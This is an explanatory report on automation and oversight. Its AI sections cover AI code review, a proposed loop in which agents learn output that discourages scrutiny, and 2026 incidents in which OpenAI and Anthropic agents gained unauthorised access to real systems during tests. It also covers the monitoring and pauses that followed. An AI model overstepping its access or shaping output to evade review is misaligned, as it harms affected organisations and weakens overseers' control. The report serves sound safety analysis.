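*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

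| Measure | Before the change | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer therefore rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that using the tools had raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

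AI reviewed 84% of the pull requests, but it replaced human reviewers on a smaller share. Humans reviewed 68%, so at least 52% had both kinds of review, and between 16% and 32% had only an AI review.

People also reviewed more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 at the end. The number with a human review rose from about 89 to 211, but the number without one rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

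The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each one doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This does not prove that reviewers paid less attention, since they may have read a change carefully before approving it without comment. But they would have needed far more time to give every change the same attention as before.

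He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes also stayed flat. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet, or code that had become harder to maintain. The merge rate is an especially poor measure of quality because the review that decides what to merge had become more lenient or automated.

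Delays followed a similar course. At the peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 114 hours from start to finish. The figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume grew. The company recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through written human review, partly by approving some automatically.

The company automated review because its reviewers could not keep up, just as Waymo's assistants could not keep up during the blackout. But the reviewers' workload had grown because of another layer of automation, which the company had adopted to increase output. The cycle can therefore start without an accident, when automating one task creates more work for the people doing the next and the organisation then automates that task too.

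#### Evidence from other projects

One company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code shows traces of AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the code may have become longer without becoming more complicated.

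The same study found that AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to have a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat the code.

Studies of open-source projects give conflicting results on how much review AI-written code receives. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those written by people, although all five agents' work was merged faster. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes when it compared changes of similar size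 by the same developer in the same month.

There is better evidence that reviewers have more code of every kind than they can review. There is little support for the idea that they approve AI-written code without proper scrutiny because a machine wrote it.

#### When the author and the reviewer are both machines

In September 2026, GitHub announced that its AI reviewer's approval can count towards the number of approvals that many projects require before anyone can merge a change (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The announcement does not mention any failure by human reviewers, so the feature is not by itself an example of answering operator failures with more automation.

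It does raise the problem of a common cause. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that an AI author and an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots, because they may have learned from the same code or come from the same family of models. He expresses the chance that a flaw escapes both as:

*P*(escape) = average *b* × average *t* + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here *b* is the chance that the author introduces a flaw in a given situation, and *t* is the chance that the reviewer misses it. The last term, the covariance, is positive if the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the author tends to introduce them.

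Suppose an AI author introduces a flaw in 5% of changes, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of the flaws that people plant to test it. If their failures were independent, 10 flaws in every 1,000 changes would get past the reviewer. But if the reviewer misses 60% of the flaws this author produces, 30 get through. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the actual number to the number expected if failures were independent. The ratio is 3 in this example and would be 1 for independent failures.

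Some evidence supports the concern. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. He also cites research by Goel and colleagues suggesting that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. His broader claim, that models which write, defend and test software will all fail together, is a hypothesis, and he says nobody has directly measured it.

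The programmers in the first experiment were human, so a human reviewer is not automatically independent either. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. GitHub now puts its AI reviewer's verdict in the overview comment of every review, even when the verdict does not count as an approval.

### A feedback loop through training

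*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes another way for weak oversight to get worse. In the proposed loop, an overseer's failure changes the automation itself, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models.

The loop starts when a tired overseer approves an agent's plan because it is fluently written. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training may favour plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and fewer details. The next overseer then has less reason to think and approves even more readily. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval is used as a substitute for careful approval, which is harder to measure.

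Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and the evidence for its links varies a great deal.

| Link | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Long use of agents weakens oversight | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session; developers report losing touch with the code they review | Fairly good for attention within a session, weaker for lasting loss of skill |
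| Weakened overseers accept fluent output | Studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy | Good for chatbots, early for agents |
| Developers learn from the approvals | Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by users' behaviour | Plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that careless permission clicks become rewards |
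| Training then favours output that discourages scrutiny | Users prefer models that agree with them, even when the agreement is unwarranted | Conjecture for agents, based on a related effect |
| The new output weakens oversight further | None from a complete loop | Conjecture |

Outside researchers would find the last three links the hardest to test, because they would need to know which approvals a developer used in training and how the next model changed. A developer could test them by training one version of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired reviewers, then comparing how easy each version's mistakes are to spot.

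If a model approves most actions, tired people produce fewer careless approvals for another model to learn from. But a developer that trained an agent on the automatic reviewer's decisions could teach the agent to satisfy that reviewer instead. Mitchell and colleagues see the wider move towards AI-generated feedback as another reason to doubt that human feedback will correct such problems.

They answer three objections to their general position:

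- **People will adapt.** Users learned how far to trust search engines, so they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, which is harder. They also think that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.
- Better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations and activity logs help only people who still have the attention and skill to use them. Some remedies, such as changes to working hours, are up to the employer.
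- **Better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that this depends on progress nobody has demonstrated. Training on users' preferences is not a safe route to it, since people often prefer output that makes them less sceptical.

The reply about adaptation is the least convincing because it relies partly on developers' own accounts and on a small early finding about brain activity during essay writing. Many people have adapted to permission requests by switching them off.

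Anthropic's experiment raises a different objection, that a machine may be better than a person at checking routine actions. If so, taking most requests away from people could be more useful than helping them pay attention to each one. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this, since their many remedies include automatic checks as well as breaks and practice without AI. The disagreement is mainly about whether people should use the attention they save to supervise agents more closely.

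### The incidents of 2026

Most of the approvals discussed so far come from a user at a keyboard. AI companies also run agents in training and in tests, often many at a time, with nobody approving each action. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

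Anthropic had similar problems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment run by another company. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities.

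#### More monitoring

Both companies used more automation to notice and stop such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced tools designed to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the activity. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

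At OpenAI, a person has the first chance to act, and the machine takes over if they are too slow. Anthropic's machine acts at once, and a person deals with the result. OpenAI's arrangement relies more on staff but limits the harm their delay can do.

OpenAI had already extended its monitoring after a smaller problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees were using a model designed to work on one task for a long time when it began to fail in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control.

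#### Pauses, staff and outsiders

The companies also acted in ways that a simple version of the cycle does not predict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. In August, OpenAI reported that many training and testing jobs involving Astra remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

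OODA Loop reported that Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside parties and briefly paused its own. It also paused for several weeks the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but training in some environments was still on hold until a person could review them or better monitoring tools were available.

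Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. Gizmodo reports that the transfers began in early April, months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents. Anthropic had recently decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Fear of what Mythos might do therefore explains the transfers better than the agents' behaviour in the tests does.

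In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw the company's pause as a positive sign and thought the important thing was for companies to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios pointed out that competitive pressure meant there was no guarantee they would. It also noted that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other people who had led related work had recently left.

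#### Whether the responses fit the cycle

The incidents fit the first step poorly. In Anthropic's three cases, the main human error was a faulty configuration made before the agents started work. That is closer to the designers' errors in Bainbridge's first irony than to an operator's failure to step in. The Hugging Face case fits better, because OpenAI took about a week after the attack to discover its agents' part in it. But there was no particular person who was supposed to watch those agents and failed to.

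The third step partly fits. Both companies increased automation and connected the change to the incidents. But automation was one of several remedies, as they also stopped work, reviewed some environments by hand and invited outside scrutiny.

But the pauses were partly a way to add automation. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training environments so it could introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI likewise restored access to its long-running model after adding monitoring. A pause of this kind ends when the new automatic layer is ready, whereas after Chatsworth the railways kept trains running for 12 years while they installed automatic brakes.

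The events of 2026 do not amount to escalation either, because automatic approval and the new automated monitoring responded to separate problems. Automatic approval was a response to people approving actions badly. The monitoring came after agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, where no user was approving actions and auto mode was not the safeguard that failed.

Automated monitoring could still lead to another round of automation. The staff who receive the new alerts have to understand what an agent has been doing, perhaps for hours, and decide how to respond. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would receive 100 false alerts a day, and clearing them would take 50 hours if each took the full 30 minutes. Staff may begin to dismiss alerts as readily as users approved requests, which would give the company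 a reason to automate the dismissals.

The monitors may also become less reliable as the agents improve. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. It added tests for this behaviour, but said that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. It gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown across the industry.

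## Whether more automation reduces total harm

An organisation may be right to automate even if automation makes its operators worse at handling emergencies. If emergencies become rare enough, operators could fail at a larger share of them and still have fewer accidents in total.

### A model of harm per hour

The argument can be written as a formula:

Harm per hour = (emergencies per hour passed to the operator × chance that the operator fails) + harm per hour from failures the automation adds

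Suppose the operators of a plant face one emergency every 1,000 hours and recover from 95% of them. In 100,000 hours they have 100 emergencies and five accidents. The company then automates part of their work, so that only one emergency every 10,000 hours reaches them. This example leaves out any failures that the automation adds.

| Arrangement | Emergencies per 100,000 hours | Share the operators recover from | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
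|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| After, with a moderate decline | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| After, at break-even | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| After, with a severe decline | 10 | 40% | 6 |

If operators recover from 60% of emergencies, they are eight times as likely to fail in one as before (40% rather than 5%), but the plant is still safer because emergencies are ten times rarer. At 50% recovery, the plant would be only as safe as before, because the failure rate would also have risen tenfold.

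The better the operators were at the start, the less their recovery rate can fall before total harm increases. If automation cut emergencies tenfold, operators who had recovered from 99% of them before would have to recover from at least 90% afterwards. A larger cut in emergencies allows a larger decline. If automation cut them twentyfold, operators who had started at 95% could fail every time and the plant would be no worse off.

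The automation can add failures that quickly cancel the gain. At 60% recovery, the company avoids one accident per 100,000 hours, so automation that causes one accident in that time brings no benefit.

A fall from 95% to 60% also doesn't prove that the operators have lost skill. Suppose that 90 of the original 100 emergencies were easy and led to one accident, while the other ten were hard and led to four. If the company automates the easy ones, operators face only the hard ones and recover from 60% of them, as they did before. Automating 90% of the emergencies prevents only one accident, because operators were already handling the easy ones well. If lost practice then causes one more accident among the hard emergencies, the total returns to five.

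The benefit of automating a task depends mainly on how often people failed at it. Counting the emergencies the machine now handles can make that benefit look much larger than it is.

### Fatal accidents by generation of airliner

Airliners provide the longest record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each. An accident counts as fatal if it kills or seriously injures anyone. The rates for the two oldest generations are from the last years in which those aircraft made enough flights for a rate to be measured.

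| Generation | First in service | What it introduced | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

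The comparison between the third and fourth generations is the most useful, because both rates cover the ten years to 2025. The older rates come from decades when airports, weather forecasts and training were also different.

Airbus reports that fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight have been 91% less frequent in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation ones. It attributes this to the electronic controls, which can stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply. Fourth-generation aircraft had no such accident in the last ten years. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025 on any type of aircraft it covers, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

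A record of zero accidents does not mean zero risk. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, and probably well over 100 million over the ten years. With no accidents in 100 million flights, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per million flights, half the third generation's rate of 0.06.

Airbus also credits regulation, training and a stronger safety culture, including the crew teamwork methods that airlines adopted in the 1970s and 1980s. It has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The newer aircraft may also differ in engine reliability or in which airlines fly them.

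Two counting choices also favour the fourth generation. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, and it leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. These choices do not explain the gap. By a rough estimate from the numbers of flights, adding the Air India crash would raise the fourth generation's rate from 0.04 to about 0.05, and removing the two MAX crashes would lower the third generation's rate from 0.14 to about 0.13.

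The accident record is stronger evidence for automation in general than for replacing the pilot. Over the last 20 years, the rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 94%, while the share of flights with both a flight computer and a terrain warning system rose from 68% to 99%. A terrain warning system detects the danger but leaves the pilot to climb, so some of the improvement came from the kind of automation that Onnasch and colleagues thought did less harm to operators.

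### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn because the force drains blood from the brain, and they can become disoriented in cloud. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a terrain warning. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a response to this problem. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) explains that the system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and prompts the pilot to act if a collision is likely. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, puts the aircraft on a safe path and hands control back.

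The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in the laboratory's earlier count. Edwards AFB reports that one of those saved was a foreign trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a similar rescue in June 2020 of an F-22 pilot who had reportedly become disoriented in poor visibility.

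The results are close to what the Air Force expected. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a projection that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. It has already saved more than 10 pilots, and the F-16 is still flying.

A count of saves is still weaker evidence than a crash rate, because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and any that it caused. Some of the pilots might also have recovered at the last moment without the system. But an unconscious pilot close to the ground is very unlikely to recover, so these saves are easier to believe than most claims of prevented accidents.

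Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, and test crews choose their conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type, which account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three in four of those deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes make up only 26% of aircraft losses, so the effect on the number of aircraft lost would be smaller.

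Auto GCAS, like train protection and unlike the automation in the plant example, acts only after the operator has failed, so pilots stay in practice at avoiding the ground. If the system catches 98% of their failures, pilots would have to fail 50 times as often before it did more harm than good. They might take more risks because they trust the system, as Hirschhorn's law of stretched systems suggests, but a fiftyfold increase in failures is hard to imagine.

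The US Navy plans to add Auto GCAS to its F/A-18 Super Hornets. In its budget request, the Navy says the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Super Hornet already has a terrain warning system. This is a plausible example of escalation, because the Navy is moving from a system that warns the pilot to one that acts, and it ties the change to fatal crashes. Some of those crashes may have involved aircraft without the warning system, which would weaken that link. Either way, it looks like escalation would reduce harm here.

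### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over a small aircraft, chooses an airport and lands there without a pilot. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces it to a 1999 crash in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The case fits the pattern of answering operator failure with more automation, because the crew were too incapacitated to intervene and Garmin automated the rest of the flight.

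Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver.

The crew were not incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* first reported that the pilot was, and later added an update saying the crew had made a conscious decision. The confusion is understandable because the aircraft had broadcast "pilot incapacitation", which is part of a standard message quoted in the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. The company managing the aircraft said both pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and chose to leave Autoland on because the situation was complex.

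According to the FAA's description, Autoland checks whether the pilot responds after an emergency descent and activates if there is no input. It therefore detects only that the pilot is doing nothing, which may be because the pilot is unconscious or is content to let the machine continue.

The difference matters because Garmin and the FAA assumed an incapacitated crew when they agreed how reliable Autoland had to be. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its crew has very little chance of ending well. That assumption let Garmin meet a lower standard than the one for automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three sets of critical equipment. The lower standard made the device cheap enough for small aircraft.

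Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashes in one emergency landing out of 100 and a healthy crew crashes in one out of 1,000. If the crew is unconscious, Autoland cuts the chance of a crash from nearly 100% to 1%. But a healthy crew that leaves the landing to Autoland and never intervenes is ten times as likely to crash as one that lands the plane itself. Autoland can therefore reduce harm or add to it, depending on whether the crew is able to fly.

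The King Air pilots could cancel Autoland, and the company said they were ready to. This would reduce the extra risk only if they noticed a fault in time. The flight manual made this harder by not mentioning that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. The pilots also found that they could talk only on the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled the system. Garmin had designed the controls mainly for passengers, so it had put little thought into what a conscious pilot would need.

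Leaving Autoland on may still have been the right decision. A sudden loss of pressure can impair people without knocking them out, and the pilots' chance of a mistake may have been much higher than one in 1,000. But the landing provides little evidence that the system is reliable, since a system that worked only half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at its first attempt. It was also not the kind of emergency that Garmin built Autoland for. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency by October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had the system.

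### Automatic emergency braking

The statistics on automatic emergency braking are better, because cars crash much more often than aircraft. The delivery company in the earlier example bought this system instead of a buzzer. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared cars of the same models with and without such systems.

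Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking. For cars with both, the reduction was 50%, and crashes of this type that caused an injury fell by 56%. These figures include any crashes that happened because drivers relied on the system and paid less attention, so the braking prevented more crashes than any such complacency caused.

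But the cars with automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often, possibly because they braked harder than the driver behind expected. Every rear-end crash has a car that strikes and a car that is struck, so a group of cars without the system might have 100 crashes of each kind. With the system, they would strike another car 50 times and be struck 120 times. The total falls from 200 to 170, a reduction of 15% rather than 50%. The comparison is crude because it ignores how severe the crashes were. The increase in cars being hit from behind should also shrink as more of the cars behind them brake automatically.

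The systems were optional on these cars, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of driver who pays for safety equipment. The crashes also occurred between 2010 and 2014, when few drivers had owned such a car for long. The study is good evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes, but weak evidence about how 20 years of relying on it affects drivers.

### What the records can miss

Accident rates count a minor crash and a disaster equally. In 2025, IATA's overall accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but the number of deaths rose from 244 to 394. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) attributes the rise to two accidents, one of them the Air India crash. One bad year is weak evidence of a trend, but automation that prevents many small accidents and causes an occasional large one could lower the accident rate while increasing deaths. To allow for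 this, the harm model would have to multiply the rate of each kind of accident by the average number of deaths it causes.

Very rare accidents also drop out of ten-year averages. Airbus now reports a ten-year rate of zero for loss-of-control accidents in fourth-generation aircraft. Air France 447 was such an accident, but it happened in 2009, so the average no longer includes it. Averaging over ten years smooths out unusual years, but it is a poor way to measure an accident that happens once every 20 years.

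Automation can also shift harm to where nobody is measuring it. Cicchino found the crashes in which cars were hit from behind only because she looked for them. Waymo's crash record doesn't include the delay its cars caused to an ambulance.

Lost skill is the hardest effect to find, because an accident rate combines how often emergencies reach the operator with how often the operator fails. Two plants could each have four accidents per 100,000 hours, one from ten emergencies with a 40% failure rate and the other from five with an 80% failure rate. They would look equally safe, but the second would depend much more on its automation continuing to work. Telling them apart requires counting the emergencies that ended well, which people have less reason to report. A simulator can supply some of this evidence, as Casner and colleagues' experiment with the 747 pilots did.

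Private and business flying shows signs of both effects. In November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American safety group, published a briefing on accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that the committee found better technology had helped to reduce these accidents, but that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills now contributed to some of them. An autopilot can hold the aircraft's height and heading while ice builds up on the wings or the fuel becomes unbalanced, much as it hid the failing engine on the China Airlines 747. The committee recommended regular hand-flying but did not oppose automation. About 40 such accidents happen in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal, and the report does not give the share that involved automation.

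### Where escalation works best

The successful systems have a narrow task, a clear trigger and an action that is usually safe even when it was unnecessary.

| System | Trigger | Automatic action | Main danger of that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The aircraft is heading for the ground and the pilot does not respond | Fly to a safe path, then return control | It interrupts what the pilot was doing |
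| Automatic braking | The car is about to hit something and the driver has not braked enough | Brake | The car behind may not stop |
| Autoland | Someone presses a button, or the aircraft detects lost pressure, erratic flying or an inactive pilot | Choose an airport and land | It cannot abandon the landing |

Autoland has a much broader task than the other two and a less precise trigger. It is still a good choice when the pilot is unconscious, because the alternative is almost certain death. Positive Train Control comes closer to the ideal, since a stopped train is normally safe.

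Giving automation a narrow task does not by itself make it safe. MCAS on the 737 MAX only had to move the stabiliser, but a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and pushing the nose down unnecessarily near the ground is dangerous.

The trigger should also keep working when the operator cannot. The force that makes a fighter pilot faint does not affect the computer, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. On Air France 447, by contrast, a system that needed airspeed readings to intervene would have failed just when the crew needed it. But automation that held a steady pitch and thrust would not have needed those readings and might have given the copilots time to work out what was wrong.

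Automation is also less likely to add harm where people already do the task badly, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands. Blocking a command is a fairly safe default, since it usually causes only a delay. A user who reads every request carefully benefits less from automation, just as a healthy pilot benefits less from Autoland than an unconscious one.

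## Organisations that answered with training, staffing or less automation

In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop became too slow on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain pulled it back when he should have pushed it forward. He also pulled against a device that automatically lowers the nose. The crash killed fifty people. Congress and the FAA responded mainly by ordering more training, rather than automation that was harder to override.

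### Training pilots to recover from a stall

The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) requires US airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and from upsets, in which the aircraft pitches or banks far more than normal. Pilots must also practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, which is close to what the crew of Air France 447 faced. The current text in eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, requires them to repeat the training every 24 months. The FAA separately urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when appropriate.

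In response to the Air France 447 crash, BEA recommended regular practice in hand-flying close to a stall, including at high altitude, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later made upset training compulsory as well.

The change was slow. US airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, ten years after the Colgan crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, one obstacle was that many simulators lacked the data to reproduce a full stall.

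The pilot training rule was also fairly cheap. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* reports that the FAA estimated the rule's benefits at $689 million, nearly double the cost, which implies a cost of roughly $350 million. By contrast, the estimated cost of Positive Train Control was about 20 times its safety benefits.

The FAA's estimate relies on 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the training might have prevented or made less severe. These accidents killed 601 people, 397 of them in two crashes. In one, USAir 427, the rudder moved to its limit, most likely because of a mechanical fault, so it is unclear how much the training would have helped. In the other, American Airlines 587, the airline's own upset training contributed to the crash.

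It is hard to tell from accident rates whether the training has worked. The FAA lists an average of one accident every two years, so even a large improvement would take many years to show. Airlines were also replacing older aircraft with ones that resist stalls automatically, which would have reduced these accidents anyway.

Simulator studies give more direct evidence about this kind of training. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they regularly practised, including a stall. The pilots responded well when each emergency came in the familiar way, but worse and much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018) later found that pilots who had trained with varied, unpredictable faults coped better with a new one than those who had trained with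 predictable faults. The groups were small, but the result supports an earlier NTSB recommendation that stall training should include unexpected stalls. An airline that repeats the same stall exercise every two years may meet the rule but gain little of the training's benefit.

### Fifteen years of manual driving in Washington

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 to hospital, according to the NTSB. The trains were running automatically. A track circuit, which uses the rails to detect trains, had failed to detect the stopped one, so the control system treated the track as clear and the moving train approached at nearly full speed.

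Metro responded by having its drivers operate the trains by hand. This reduced automation but did not repair the part that had failed. Metro has one automatic system that drives the trains and another that keeps them apart, and the second still relied on track circuits. Manual driving helped mainly by giving drivers a reason to watch the track.

According to NRC's *Safety Culture Communicator* (2011), which uses the collision as a case study, Metro had developed an improved circuit test after a near-collision in 2005. The test would have found the faulty circuit, but Metro did not use it across the network.

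Early explanations of the crash were also unreliable. In *Making Automation Work*, published in Communications of the ACM the same year, David Woods warned designers against thinking that "a little more technology will solve the problem". He also suggested that wet leaves might have caused the collision and that the automation had worked as designed. An organisation that changed its level of automation because of that explanation would have responded to the wrong failure.

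#### Why automatic operation returned

Metro switched the Red Line back to automatic operation on 15 December 2024, and the other lines followed by June 2025. According to WTOP's *Metro to begin transition to self-driving trains in December* (2024), Metro said it had fixed the problems behind the 2009 crash, including the faulty circuits, and cited a 2022 review by a public transport association that found automatic trains safer.

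WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a presentation to the board of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro, lists the benefits:

- **Safety.** Trains had not passed any red signals on the Red Line since the change, compared with three cases on the lines where people still drove.
- **Speed.** A trip from one end of the Red Line to the other took 66 minutes, down from 70.
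- **Cost.** Metro expected to save about $7 million a year once every line was automatic and trains ran at the speeds their designers intended.

The reference to red signals means the case partly fits the five-step pattern after all. Metro had given drivers more to do after an automatic system failed, and 15 years later it cited drivers' mistakes as one reason to automate again. But it also wanted faster and cheaper trains, so it might have made the change even if no driver had passed a red signal.

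Three cases in under four months were weak evidence, since the manual lines together ran more trains than the Red Line. The later record is stronger, as WMATA (2026) reports that no train in automatic operation has passed a red signal since the whole network switched to it in June 2025.

#### Trains that missed the platform

Automatic trains had a different problem. They sometimes stopped beyond the platform, so passengers could not get on or off.

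| Period | Overruns on the Red Line (automatic) | Overruns on all other lines (manual) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

In April 2025, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees Metro's safety, refused to approve automatic operation on more lines. It said Metro had not adequately identified and dealt with the hazards of overruns (WMSC, 2025). One of the commission's engineers said that a train could hit track workers or equipment, and that passengers might be unable to leave in an emergency (WTOP, *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*).

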